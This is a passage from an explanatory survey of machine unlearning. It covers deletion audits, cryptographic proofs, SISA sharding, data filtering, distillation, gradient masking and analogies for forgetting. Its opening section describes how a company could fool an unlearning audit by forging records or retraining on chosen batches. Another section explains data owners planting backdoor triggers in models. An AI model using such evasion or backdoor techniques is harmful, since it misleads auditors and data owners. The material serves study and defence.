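*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), by Zhang, Chen, Shen and Li, presents two ways for a dishonest company to pass an audit. One is to alter the old record as already described. This method's errors were mostly below 10⁻³, and Suliman and colleagues found it about as inaccurate as the earlier forgeries, so a careful auditor should catch it.

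The other works whatever the error threshold is. The company does retrain without the deleted data, but it picks batches of the remaining data that preserve the deleted data's influence. The record of this run is genuine, so every step repeats with zero error, and the record would pass even the strict rule of Baluta and colleagues.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attack replaces each deleted example with the nearest remaining example of the same class. The paper argues that this works well only if the replacement happens to have nearly the same gradient. Otherwise the retrained model loses whatever was specific to the deleted example, and the company gains little from cheating. The attack is therefore a greater concern for data with close copies than for rare, isolated records.

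### Marks planted by the data owner

A data owner can also prepare a test before giving a company the data. Suppose a photographer adds a small yellow square to some of her pictures and labels them "aeroplane". A model trained on them learns to classify any picture with the square as an aeroplane. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor. After asking for deletion, she sends the company's model new pictures with the square and checks whether it still classifies them as aeroplanes.

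This test can give a numerical guarantee. Suppose a model that still has the marked pictures outputs "aeroplane" 90 percent of the time, and a model without them does so 10 percent of the time. The photographer sends ten pictures and concludes that the company kept her data if at least five produce "aeroplane". If the outputs are independent, she wrongly accuses an honest company 0.16 percent of the time and misses a dishonest one 0.015 percent of the time. She needs no access to the parameters or the training record.

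*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* tested both attacks against Athena, a scheme of this kind. Athena nearly always detected the fraud when the company only forged its record, because the model was unchanged and still responded to the mark. When the company retrained on chosen batches, Athena nearly always accepted the result, just as it accepted honest retraining. Combining marks with a check of the record would help an owner catch a forged record, but not retraining on chosen batches.

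The main weakness is that the guarantee covers only the mark. The company controls the training and may be able to remove the backdoor while keeping everything else the model learned from the pictures. *TruVRF* (2024) predicts that existing backdoor defences will do this, and adds that backdoors raise security concerns. Anyone who discovers the yellow square could use it to make the model misclassify pictures. Marks also have to be in the data before training, so they can't help people whose data a company has already collected.

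*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes several variations. In one, the model shows no backdoor at first, and the hidden response appears only after the company removes the forget set. This makes it harder for the company to cheat by erasing the mark, because the owner checks that a response has appeared. IndirectVerify pairs a trigger with a second example whose prediction the trigger affects. WaterDrum plants a fingerprint in advance to check language models through their answers alone. All of these methods still test the effect of planted material, so the owner has to assume that the company treated the rest of the data the same way.

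### Cryptographic proof of the procedure

If unlearning is defined as a procedure, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out the procedure. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company first publishes commitments, which are codes that tie it to a specific dataset and model without revealing either. It then proves that running the stated training steps on that dataset produces that model. When someone asks for data to be deleted, the company retrains the model without that data and publishes a new proof.

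Wang and colleagues (not the team that removed facts about Harry Potter) designed zkUnlearner so that the company never has to change the committed dataset. Each example i has a bit bᵢ, which is 1 if the example stays and 0 if it goes. Every training step uses the average gradient

(sum of bᵢ × gradient of example i) / (sum of bᵢ)

In the regression at w = 0, the four gradients are −2, −6, 0 and −8, and their average is −4. Setting the bit for (2, 3) to zero changes the average to −10/3. The system also combines each new set of bits with the previous one so that a zero can never turn back into a one, and the company can't restore the example later. The proof doesn't reveal which examples the company deleted or how many. With a separate bit for each input feature, a company could remove the pixels that show a face and keep the rest of the photograph.

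Such a proof doesn't prevent retraining on chosen batches, because the company can prove that it used whatever batches it picked. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the batches with a verifiable random function, which generates numbers that the company can't manipulate and others can check. With 256 examples, one deletion and batches of ten, this reduces the company's options from 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible batches to 26 per pass through the data. The chance of finding a useful forgery falls greatly, but Wang and colleagues can't say how small it becomes, because it depends on the model, the data and the tolerance. The company must also be unable to discard an unfavourable draw and start again.

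Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example, since the near-copy will still be used in training. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second proof. The company must show, for each example in a batch, whether that example's gradient is within a set distance of the deleted example's gradient. The auditor can then flag the examples that are close.

The experiments were very small. The larger of the two models was a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. For one training step on 50 examples, the proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to check. The checking time stays the same however many steps the proof covers, but the time to produce it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Proving a million steps would take about 11 days for this network, which has only a few dozen parameters, so the method is far from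 practical for language models.

The proof system needs a trusted setup, so the outsider also has to trust that nobody kept the setup's secret values, which could be used to produce false proofs. The proof covers only the data and model that the company committed to, so it doesn't rule out a second copy of the data elsewhere or show that the model answering the public's questions is the committed one. Other researchers have instead run the computation inside a protected part of a processor, which requires trusting the hardware and its manufacturer.

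zkUnlearner is also limited to proving retraining. A company could in principle prove that it ran a thousand steps of NPO, but this would be little evidence of removal, because NPO has no guarantee for neural networks. Proof that a company correctly ran the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues would be more useful, since that method has a known error limit for the linear models it covers. Wang and colleagues leave proofs for approximate unlearning to future work.

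### Near-copies of the deleted data

Even a perfect proof of retraining may not give people what they wanted. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (January 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the training data include altered versions of a deleted example. They built three image datasets by perturbing selected pictures, and a text dataset by paraphrasing questions and answers, with 50 similar versions of each target.

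For the image models, researchers deleted one picture, retrained from scratch and tried to reconstruct the picture from the model. The reconstruction still closely resembled the deleted picture when similar pictures stayed in the dataset, but did not resemble it when there were none. The language models gave a comparable result with eight approximate unlearning methods. The unlearned models' answers to the deleted questions were almost always closer to the original answers when the training data contained paraphrases.

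Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that even retraining fails to meet the definition of unlearning. By the standard of the retrained reference, though, retraining did what it should, and the content comes from similar files that nobody asked to delete. The image test can't show otherwise, because a reconstruction of an altered copy will look like the original. The researchers also chose only a few target pictures per dataset, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

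The distinction may not matter much to the person who asked for deletion. If a woman's portrait appears in the training data as ten slightly different crops and her request names only one, the company could give her valid proof that it retrained without that file, and the model could still reproduce her face.

Xu and colleagues propose deleting every training image whose similarity to the target exceeds a threshold, then retraining the model. For language models, they add random noise to the model's internal representation of the target text, so that unlearning extends to similar wordings. Both changes tended to improve the results. But deleting more data raises problems that Wang and colleagues leave unresolved in their work on near-copies. The similar files may belong to other people who want them kept, and processing them all takes more computation. A malicious data owner could also submit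 close imitations of a competitor's data and then request the deletion of those imitations, which would also remove the competitor's data from the model.

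## Building models that never hold the information, or hold it in one place

Most of the methods described so far start from a trained model whose developer did not plan for deletion. A developer can instead prepare before training, by training separate models on separate parts of the data, leaving the unwanted material out, or confining it to parameters that are easy to delete. A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one. These approaches take more computation than a few steps of gradient ascent, and some require the developer to predict what will need to be removed.

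### Retraining in parts

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a scheme called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer divides the dataset into shards that share no examples and trains one model on each. The models never exchange parameters or gradients. To classify a photograph, the developer runs all the models and takes a majority vote. If someone asks for a photograph to be deleted from the dataset, only the model trained on it needs retraining. This is exact unlearning, because the retrained system is what the same scheme would have produced without the photograph.

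If there are ten equal shards and training time is proportional to the amount of data, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume, retraining one model takes a tenth of the original computation.

Dividing each shard into slices reduces retraining further. The developer trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the parameters before adding each slice. With ten slices and the same number of passes through the data at every stage, training takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of time. If the deleted photograph is in the eighth slice, the developer restarts from the parameters saved before that slice was added and repeats only the last three stages, which take 27 units. Averaged over all ten slices, retraining takes 38.5 units, or 70 percent of the shard's training time, so a typical deletion takes 7 percent of the original computation.

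SISA saves less when several requests arrive together, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. Ten random deletions affect 6.5 of the ten shards on average, and fifty affect nearly all of them. A company that handles requests in batches would therefore gain little from SISA.

Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), accuracy holds up on simple tasks, but complex tasks need methods such as transfer learning, in which each model starts from a network already trained on other data. Retraining a shard can't remove information that came from that starting network.

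SISA suits large language models poorly. Even a tenth of the computation needed to train one is a very large amount, and ten models each trained on a tenth of the text would probably write worse than one trained on all of it. A majority vote works for class labels, but ten models may write ten different paragraphs. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which used SISA to generate synthetic data, handled this problem by pooling samples from all the models. A developer could average the models' probabilities for each next word, but would have to run all ten models every time. Random sharding also spreads a topic across every model, so removing a fact that appears in thousands of documents would require retraining all ten, which eliminates the saving.

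Researchers still use the scheme for smaller networks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove a whole class from image classifiers, and divides the data into structured subsets to limit retraining to the affected ones.

### Filtering the training data

If a developer knows in advance that a model should not learn about a topic, the simplest solution is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

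The filter has two stages. A language model first drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A plain text search then keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92 percent of the dataset. For the rest, a small classifier estimates whether they concern the topic. It needed about 0.8 percent of the computation used for training. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

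O'Brien and colleagues also found a fault in WMDP, the usual test of such knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer text separately, so that the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, filtering lowered scores, but somewhat less than circuit breaking, the unlearning method that Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting.

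In the relearning tests, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

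The filtered models did not do measurably worse on 53 MMLU subjects outside the filtered field or on tests of reading comprehension and common sense. The researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The models were also weak, because training stopped once the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions. None had been trained to hold a conversation.

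Filtering fails when the information comes from the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues had predicted. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences survived both further training and an abstract in the prompt. This matters less if the user can find the right paper, because they already have much of what the model would tell them, although a model could still help a novice to understand it. A company that runs its model as a service could even benefit, by giving only vetted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

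Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic text from the training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being rude, unlike answering virology questions, doesn't require precise facts. O'Brien's team also tried supplementing their filter by training on false biology documents, but this often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

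Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, mentioned filtering in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether a commercial filter resembles the one in this experiment.

A filter also misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* misses 2 percent of the relevant documents, and that 56 percent of the documents it flags are harmless. The missed documents may matter more as models improve, because a more capable model can learn from fewer examples.

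### Copying a model's outputs into a new one

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data can't filter that data without retraining from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method between unlearning and full retraining. They started from distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

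Their first experiment tests the best that training on outputs could achieve. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. The second is the retrained reference for a model that should lose its Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model on both English and Korean text. For each next word, the training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

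sum over all possible words of p × log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for the word and q is the student's. It is zero only if the two models give every word the same probability. They also trained a student with random starting parameters on the same outputs. The divergence fell close to zero for both students.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates and counted whichever result best restored the ability. The student that had once known Korean regained it quickly. The student with the random start learned about as slowly as the English-only model. A second experiment had the same result, using 300-million-parameter models that were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

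A model with two parameters, a and b, shows that models with different weights can produce the same outputs. The model outputs a × b × x, and the ability to be removed is returning x, which requires ab = 1. The original model has a = 1 and b = 1. Unlearning sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1. A model that never had the ability might have a = 0 and b = 0.01, where the second value is left over from a small random initialization. Both models output zero for every x, so no input can distinguish them. If both are then trained on the example x = 1 with a target of 1, the gradient for a is proportional to b, so the first step changes a by 100 times as much in the unlearned model. With a step size of 0.1, the unlearned model is more than halfway to the target after 6 steps, while the other takes 56 steps.

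This is a problem for every method that uses the model's outputs to measure success. Georgiev and colleagues estimate what a retrained model would output, but Korean was easy to recover even from a model that matched the real outputs almost perfectly. The formal definition of unlearning rules out such a result, because it covers any property one could check in a model, including whether it relearns Korean within a few steps. A weaker definition that compares only outputs would allow it.

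The experiment has limits. The outputs matched closely but not exactly, and only on the kinds of text used in training. The models were tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, a far larger share than would normally be behind an ability a developer wants to remove.

A developer can unlearn an ability and then distil the resulting model, the teacher, into a randomly initialised student. The teacher's outputs no longer demonstrate the ability, so the student has nothing to learn it from. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every word equal probability on text it should forget. Students relearned the ability more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

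Distillation also copies the teacher's faults. On arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU solved 62 percent of the retained problems and still solved 6.8 percent of the forbidden ones, while the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt solved 80 percent and 1.3 percent. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

### Partial damage

Training a new student from scratch takes about as much computation as retraining, although it needs far fewer labels. Lee and colleagues therefore devised a variant called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it and then repairs the damage by distillation. The damaged parameters are

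θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to start training, α sets the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the student starts at random. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the damage therefore comes from shrinking the parameters, and the researchers found that the size of the noise made little difference.

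The unlearned model serves as the teacher. Repair continues until the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. For Korean, the relation was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent as much computation. Only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data needed labels.

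The real saving in computation may be smaller, because the comparison counts training steps and each distillation step also runs the teacher. For a teacher of the same size, this is usually estimated to add about a third to the computation per step. If the steps are otherwise alike and the teacher's outputs aren't stored in advance, 60 to 80 percent of the steps means 80 to 107 percent of the computation. The method would still need fewer labels, and a company that was going to distil its model anyway would need little extra computation.

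UNDO had weaker results on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by about 4.9 percent on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as Google used for the original training. This is plausible, but no one has tested it by running the full repair on a model of that size.

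### Whether cheap and robust removal is possible

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post that one of the paper's authors describes as a personal account, draws a much stronger conclusion. He thinks that removal that is robust and takes little computation may be unattainable. He argues that networks learn parameters that help with many predictions at once, rather than storing abilities as separate pieces. Removing an ability means rebuilding whatever structure supports it, and the computation this takes should grow with the amount of structure. Methods that use little computation leave the structure in place, so a little training reconnects it. "Existing methods don't work, and I suspect that no method will," he writes. He thinks that enough damage to the network is necessary but not sufficient for robust removal.

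The record of unlearning on large models supports him, and methods published in 2026 still lose much of their effect in relearning tests. But the experiment with Korean tested only training on outputs. It shows that matching outputs perfectly is not enough, but a method that chooses its parameter changes more directly might still succeed. No theorem sets a minimum amount of computation for unlearning in neural networks, and for linear models the certified method of Guo and colleagues takes little computation and has a proof.

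His argument also gives some hope for small targets. If the computation needed grows with the structure that has to change, removing an isolated fact should take much less than removing a language. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays fit this, although facts added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. He allows that suppression may be enough against weaker threats, and that removal might take little computation if developers could build sparse networks whose workings people fully understood. His claim is most convincing for broad abilities that a large network learned early and uses for many things.

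### Sending gradients to chosen parameters

Training can spread information over the whole network, which makes it hard to remove, so a developer can try to control where it goes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changes the step that computes the gradients. For each example, the developer supplies a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradients as they pass back through the network. A one lets a gradient through and a zero blocks it. Texts on the unwanted topic then mainly change a region set aside for them, and deleting that region after training should remove what the model learned about the topic.

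Their unlearning procedure adds extra units to some layers, trains the model from scratch while steering the chosen words towards those units, and then deletes the units. A few steps of ordinary training repair the damage from the deletion. They tested it on a model with 28 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total.

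When every forest story was labeled, filtering resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, even after further training on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing made the model perform worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the tolerance of missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Suppose a model's prediction on the unwanted topic is u + v, the correct value is 1, and v is the parameter set aside for deletion. Labelled texts change only v. If they have already raised v to 0.9, the error on an unlabelled text is only 0.1, and the correction is split equally between the two parameters, so u ends at 0.05. Deleting v then removes nearly everything. If a filter discarded the labelled texts instead, training on the unlabelled ones would raise u to 1. In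 practice the two kinds of text arrive mixed. If a fifth of the texts lack labels and the training steps are small, u ends at about 0.17, which is worse than 0.05 but much better than 1.

Absorption can extend to related topics. In another experiment, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. Afterward, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed.

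They also tried the method on a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words connected with virology. Deleting the region at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on biology papers. After a short repair and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, which means the typical probability of the correct next word was about 17 percent lower on biology and 3 percent lower on ordinary text. The effect is selective, and leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed it, but a fall of 17 percent is far from removing virology.

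### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on gradient routing, developed a stricter version of it called selective gradient masking (SGTM). A language model's layers contain attention heads, which combine information from different words, and hidden units, which process the activations for each word. SGTM reserves some heads and some units in every layer for the unwanted topic. The table shows how it treats three groups of training text.

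| Training text | Reserved parameters during the calculation | Parameters that the gradient changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the unwanted topic | Active | Reserved ones only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Active | All |
| Clearly on other topics | Set to zero | All except the reserved ones |

The last group trains the model to work without the reserved parameters, which the developer permanently sets to zero after training. The earlier version blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients that reached other parameters and let through some updates from unwanted text. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards those for the protected parameters just before the update.

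The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic, and a model with 64 million parameters. The researchers deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on English plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Filtering out only the labelled Spanish before training would have let all of the unlabelled text through. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the test covered only models with 8 to 64 million parameters, so applying the trend to models thousands of times larger is a long extrapolation.

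The second test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The unwanted topic was biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text according to Wikipedia's own imperfect classifier. One of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units were enough to hold it. The comparison included a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each result as the percentage of computation lost. A loss of 95 percent means that an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 5 percent of its training.

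| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative values arise because the filtered models were trained on other articles in place of the removed ones. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Whether it is better than the weak filter depends on the developer's priorities. SGTM left the model with the equivalent of 1 percent of normal biology training, compared with 5 percent for the weak filter, but did much more harm to the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

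In the relearning test, the model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps of further training to relearn biology and the SGTM model took 350, hence the paper's claim of a sevenfold improvement. But filtering did about as well, at 325 steps for the weak filter and 350 for the strict one, so SGTM's advantage over filtering is mainly in handling bad labels. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer questions on hazardous subjects well enough to test. They expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to information supplied in the prompt.

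### Choosing what to remove before training

Filtering, gradient routing and SGTM all require the developer to know before training what may have to be removed. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but somebody still has to name the topic. Developers can do this for hazardous biology, which they already watch for. These methods don't help when a customer asks a company to delete her data a year after training, or when a court later rules against the use of a particular book. SISA can handle such requests because it can delete any example, but the training data must be split into shards from the start, and SISA saves little retraining when the target is spread across them. Distillation lets the developer choose the target afterwards, but it needs almost as much computation as retraining.

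Developers could reserve parameters for many topics in case they need to delete one later, but this weakens the model even if they never do. Before the deletion, the Wikipedia model with full masking was much worse at biology than an ordinary model, a drop equivalent to losing 85 percent of its training, because biology articles could change only a small part of the network. Looser masks reduced this drop and still allowed strong forgetting. Each language-model experiment confined a single topic, so the experiments did not test how many topics a network could hold this way.

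## Comparisons with physical processes, and where they fail

People often explain unlearning by comparing a model to something familiar, such as a hard disk, a cake or a brain. Each comparison attributes a property to the model and suggests a conclusion about whether information can be removed. Some comparisons fail because models don't have the property, while others fail because the conclusion doesn't follow even though models do have it.

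### Wiping a disk

A disk stores each file in numbered blocks. To wipe a file, a program looks up its blocks, overwrites them with zeros and reads them back to confirm that the file is gone from that disk. The other files are unchanged. Axios' *Machine forgetting* calls deletion from computer storage straightforward and contrasts it with neural networks, which learn relationships between pieces of data. In the article, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says a model "isn't a repository where all the facts are cataloged."

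A model is a file on a disk, so each of its parameters has an address. A developer can find the five-millionth parameter and set it to zero, or wipe the whole file. But no address belongs to a particular training example, so the developer can't look up what to overwrite. Reading the parameter back shows only that it is now zero, not what the model has lost.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Mechanical Mind* (Manab, 2024) rejects the comparison between a model and a table of data, but one of its calculations still relies on part of that comparison. Manab cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 has 1.7 trillion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 0.13 parameters per token. Manab infers that deleting one or two parameters should be enough to remove a 13-word sentence, and that the problem is not knowing which ones. The calculation treats the training data as if they were divided among the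 parameters like files among blocks on a disk. But each training batch changes nearly all the parameters, so the sentence may not be stored in any one or two of them.

The comparison works better for the training dataset. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can delete an item from the dataset before training, as from a database. Deleting an item from a database can still leave copies elsewhere. Manab notes that search engines keep data on several servers and in temporary stores.

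Suppression is also similar to ordinary file deletion on a disk, which often removes only the entry that records where a file's blocks are. The file disappears from its folder, but recovery software can still read the blocks until something overwrites them. An unlearned model that refuses to answer a question may likewise still contain the answer. However, the disk's owner can overwrite the blocks afterwards, while the model's owner has no record of where the information is stored.

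### Baked cakes and smoothies

According to Axios, Microsoft researchers compared unlearning to "trying to remove specific ingredients from a baked cake" and said it seemed nearly impossible. *Machine Unlearning – A Potential Option for Remedy?*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, quotes the news site Dark Reading, which says that deleting personal data is normally like picking carrots out of a salad, but that deleting it from a trained language model is more like retrieving a whole strawberry from a smoothie.

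Both comparisons correctly imply that a training example doesn't survive in the model as a separate piece. They also suggest that removal is close to impossible, but mixing prevents removal only when nobody can calculate what each example contributed. The one-parameter regression used earlier mixes its three data points thoroughly, and no part of the slope 23/14 belongs to the point (3, 6). Yet anyone who knows the two totals, 23 and 14, can subtract that point's contributions of 18 and 9 to get 5/5 = 1, exactly the slope that retraining gives.

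A baker can't turn a cake back into batter because the chemical changes can't be reversed, but a developer can restore model parameters saved before an example entered training. The developer can also retrain on the retained data, because training doesn't use up data the way baking uses up flour. The obstacle for a large model is the amount of computation required.

In another respect, these comparisons make unlearning look too easy. Farella Braun + Martel point out that a blender can't create new strawberries, whereas a generative model can produce something that resembles the removed data. Getting the strawberry out of the smoothie would be enough, but as the Mickey Mouse example showed, a model can draw a character even if it never trained on the original drawings.

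Liu uses a cake analogy to suggest compensation as an alternative to unlearning. If Bob eats Alice's cheesecake, Alice would much rather have money or another cheesecake than have Bob vomit up the first one. Data in a trained model are similarly hard to return, so Liu suggests considering data markets, in which owners receive enough compensation that they don't ask for unlearning. Liu acknowledges that the analogy misses some cases, such as when Bob has already digested the cake.

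The comparison also treats data as something that gets used up. Alice no longer has her cheesecake, but a photographer still has her pictures after a company trains on them. She objects to what the company can do with them from then on. Payment may settle that complaint if she sells pictures for a living, but it is a poor remedy for a patient whose medical records ended up in a training set, because the patient never wanted to sell them.

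### Forgetting in a brain

Manab proposes treating a deep learning model as a "mechanical brain". Deleting one memory from a brain might damage others, and Manab cites reports that deleting one person's information from a model also removed information about people with the same or similar names. Manab concludes that it would be wiser to keep personal data out of such models in the first place.

That advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with brains. The deletions that affected people with similar names are direct evidence that unlearning can damage information it wasn't meant to remove. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* show directly that leaving material out of the training data makes it harder to recover later.

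The closest parallel is in relearning. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to memorise them again. He saved about a third of the time after a day and about a fifth after a month. The method can detect a trace of a list that a person can no longer recite. Relearning tests on language models use the same idea, and supposedly lost knowledge often comes back quickly in these tests as well.

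However, fast relearning can have different causes. The earlier model that outputs a × b × x relearned quickly because one of its two parameters was already in place, but the time Ebbinghaus saved doesn't show whether his brain kept anything comparable. It also doesn't show how much an unlearned model has kept. Researchers have to test the model to find that out, and they can test it more strictly than anyone can test a person, because they can train a second model without the data and compare the two.

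A model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, so personal data in a model don't fade with age. Comparing unlearning to human forgetting, which happens without effort, can also create the false expectation that they do. Further training on other material may weaken the data, but only as a side effect that depends on the material.

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) ask whether machine forgetting can mirror the way people and institutions forget. They separate three conditions: never having known something (or having forgotten it so completely that there is no difference), having forgotten it imperfectly, and knowing it but choosing not to act on it. Exact unlearning corresponds to the first. Under their minimal definition of knowledge, a system knows a fact if it has encoded the fact in a way that lets it reproduce or act on it.

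Suppressing information in a model resembles a person knowing something and choosing not to act on it, but "choosing" describes people better than models. A doctor who keeps a patient's secret has professional duties and can lose her licence for breaking them. A model's filter has no comparable safeguard, and anyone who has the parameters can remove it. A patient who is satisfied with a doctor's discretion may therefore have good reason to demand more than suppression from a company.

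### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Removing information from a model can be compared to erasing information in physics, where there is an exact result. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* explains the argument with a particle that sits in one of two wells, separated by a barrier. One well stands for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, an experimenter lowers the barrier, tilts the wells so that the particle ends up in the 1 well wherever it started, and then restores the original shape.

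Two possible starting positions have become one, so the uncertainty about the particle has fallen by one bit. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, and this appears as heat. If the two starting positions are equally likely, the average heat is at least

k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. Bérut and colleagues tested this with a microscopic particle in two wells made of laser light. When they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell towards the limit.

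At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so the limit for erasing all of them is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. A one-watt lamp uses that much energy in a third of a nanosecond. The true minimum is lower because some bit values in a model are more likely than others.

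Real computation takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Manab cites an estimate of about 50 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, for retraining GPT-4. If the model has 1.7 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, Landauer's minimum for erasing all of it would be about 8 × 10⁻⁸ joules, smaller by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹.

The comparison fails because the limit depends on how many bits are reset, not on which information is removed. Setting every parameter to zero is easy and removes the data, along with everything else the model learned. If a developer somehow had the parameters of the retrained reference, overwriting the old model with them would unlearn the data perfectly, but the same minimum would apply because the same number of bits would be reset. The limit therefore doesn't account for the hard part of unlearning, which is working out which values to write.

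Philosophers and physicists also disagree about the derivation. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, argues that equating the entropy of information with thermodynamic entropy is a mistake. He attributes most of the entropy created by erasure at molecular scales to the need to stop random thermal motion from disrupting the process. If he is right, the practical minimum is higher, but it still depends on how a device resets its bits and not on what the bits mean.

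Norton's distinction between strong and weak erasure is more useful here than the limit itself. Both kinds use a single procedure that brings the system to the same final state whatever state it started in. Strong erasure must also leave the surroundings in the same state every time, while weak erasure may leave a trace of the starting state there, in which case the data have only moved. Norton's idealised example is a one-molecule gas trapped in the left or right half of a cylinder, which is then turned through 90 degrees. The molecule's horizontal position is now the same in both cases, but its height still shows which half it came from.

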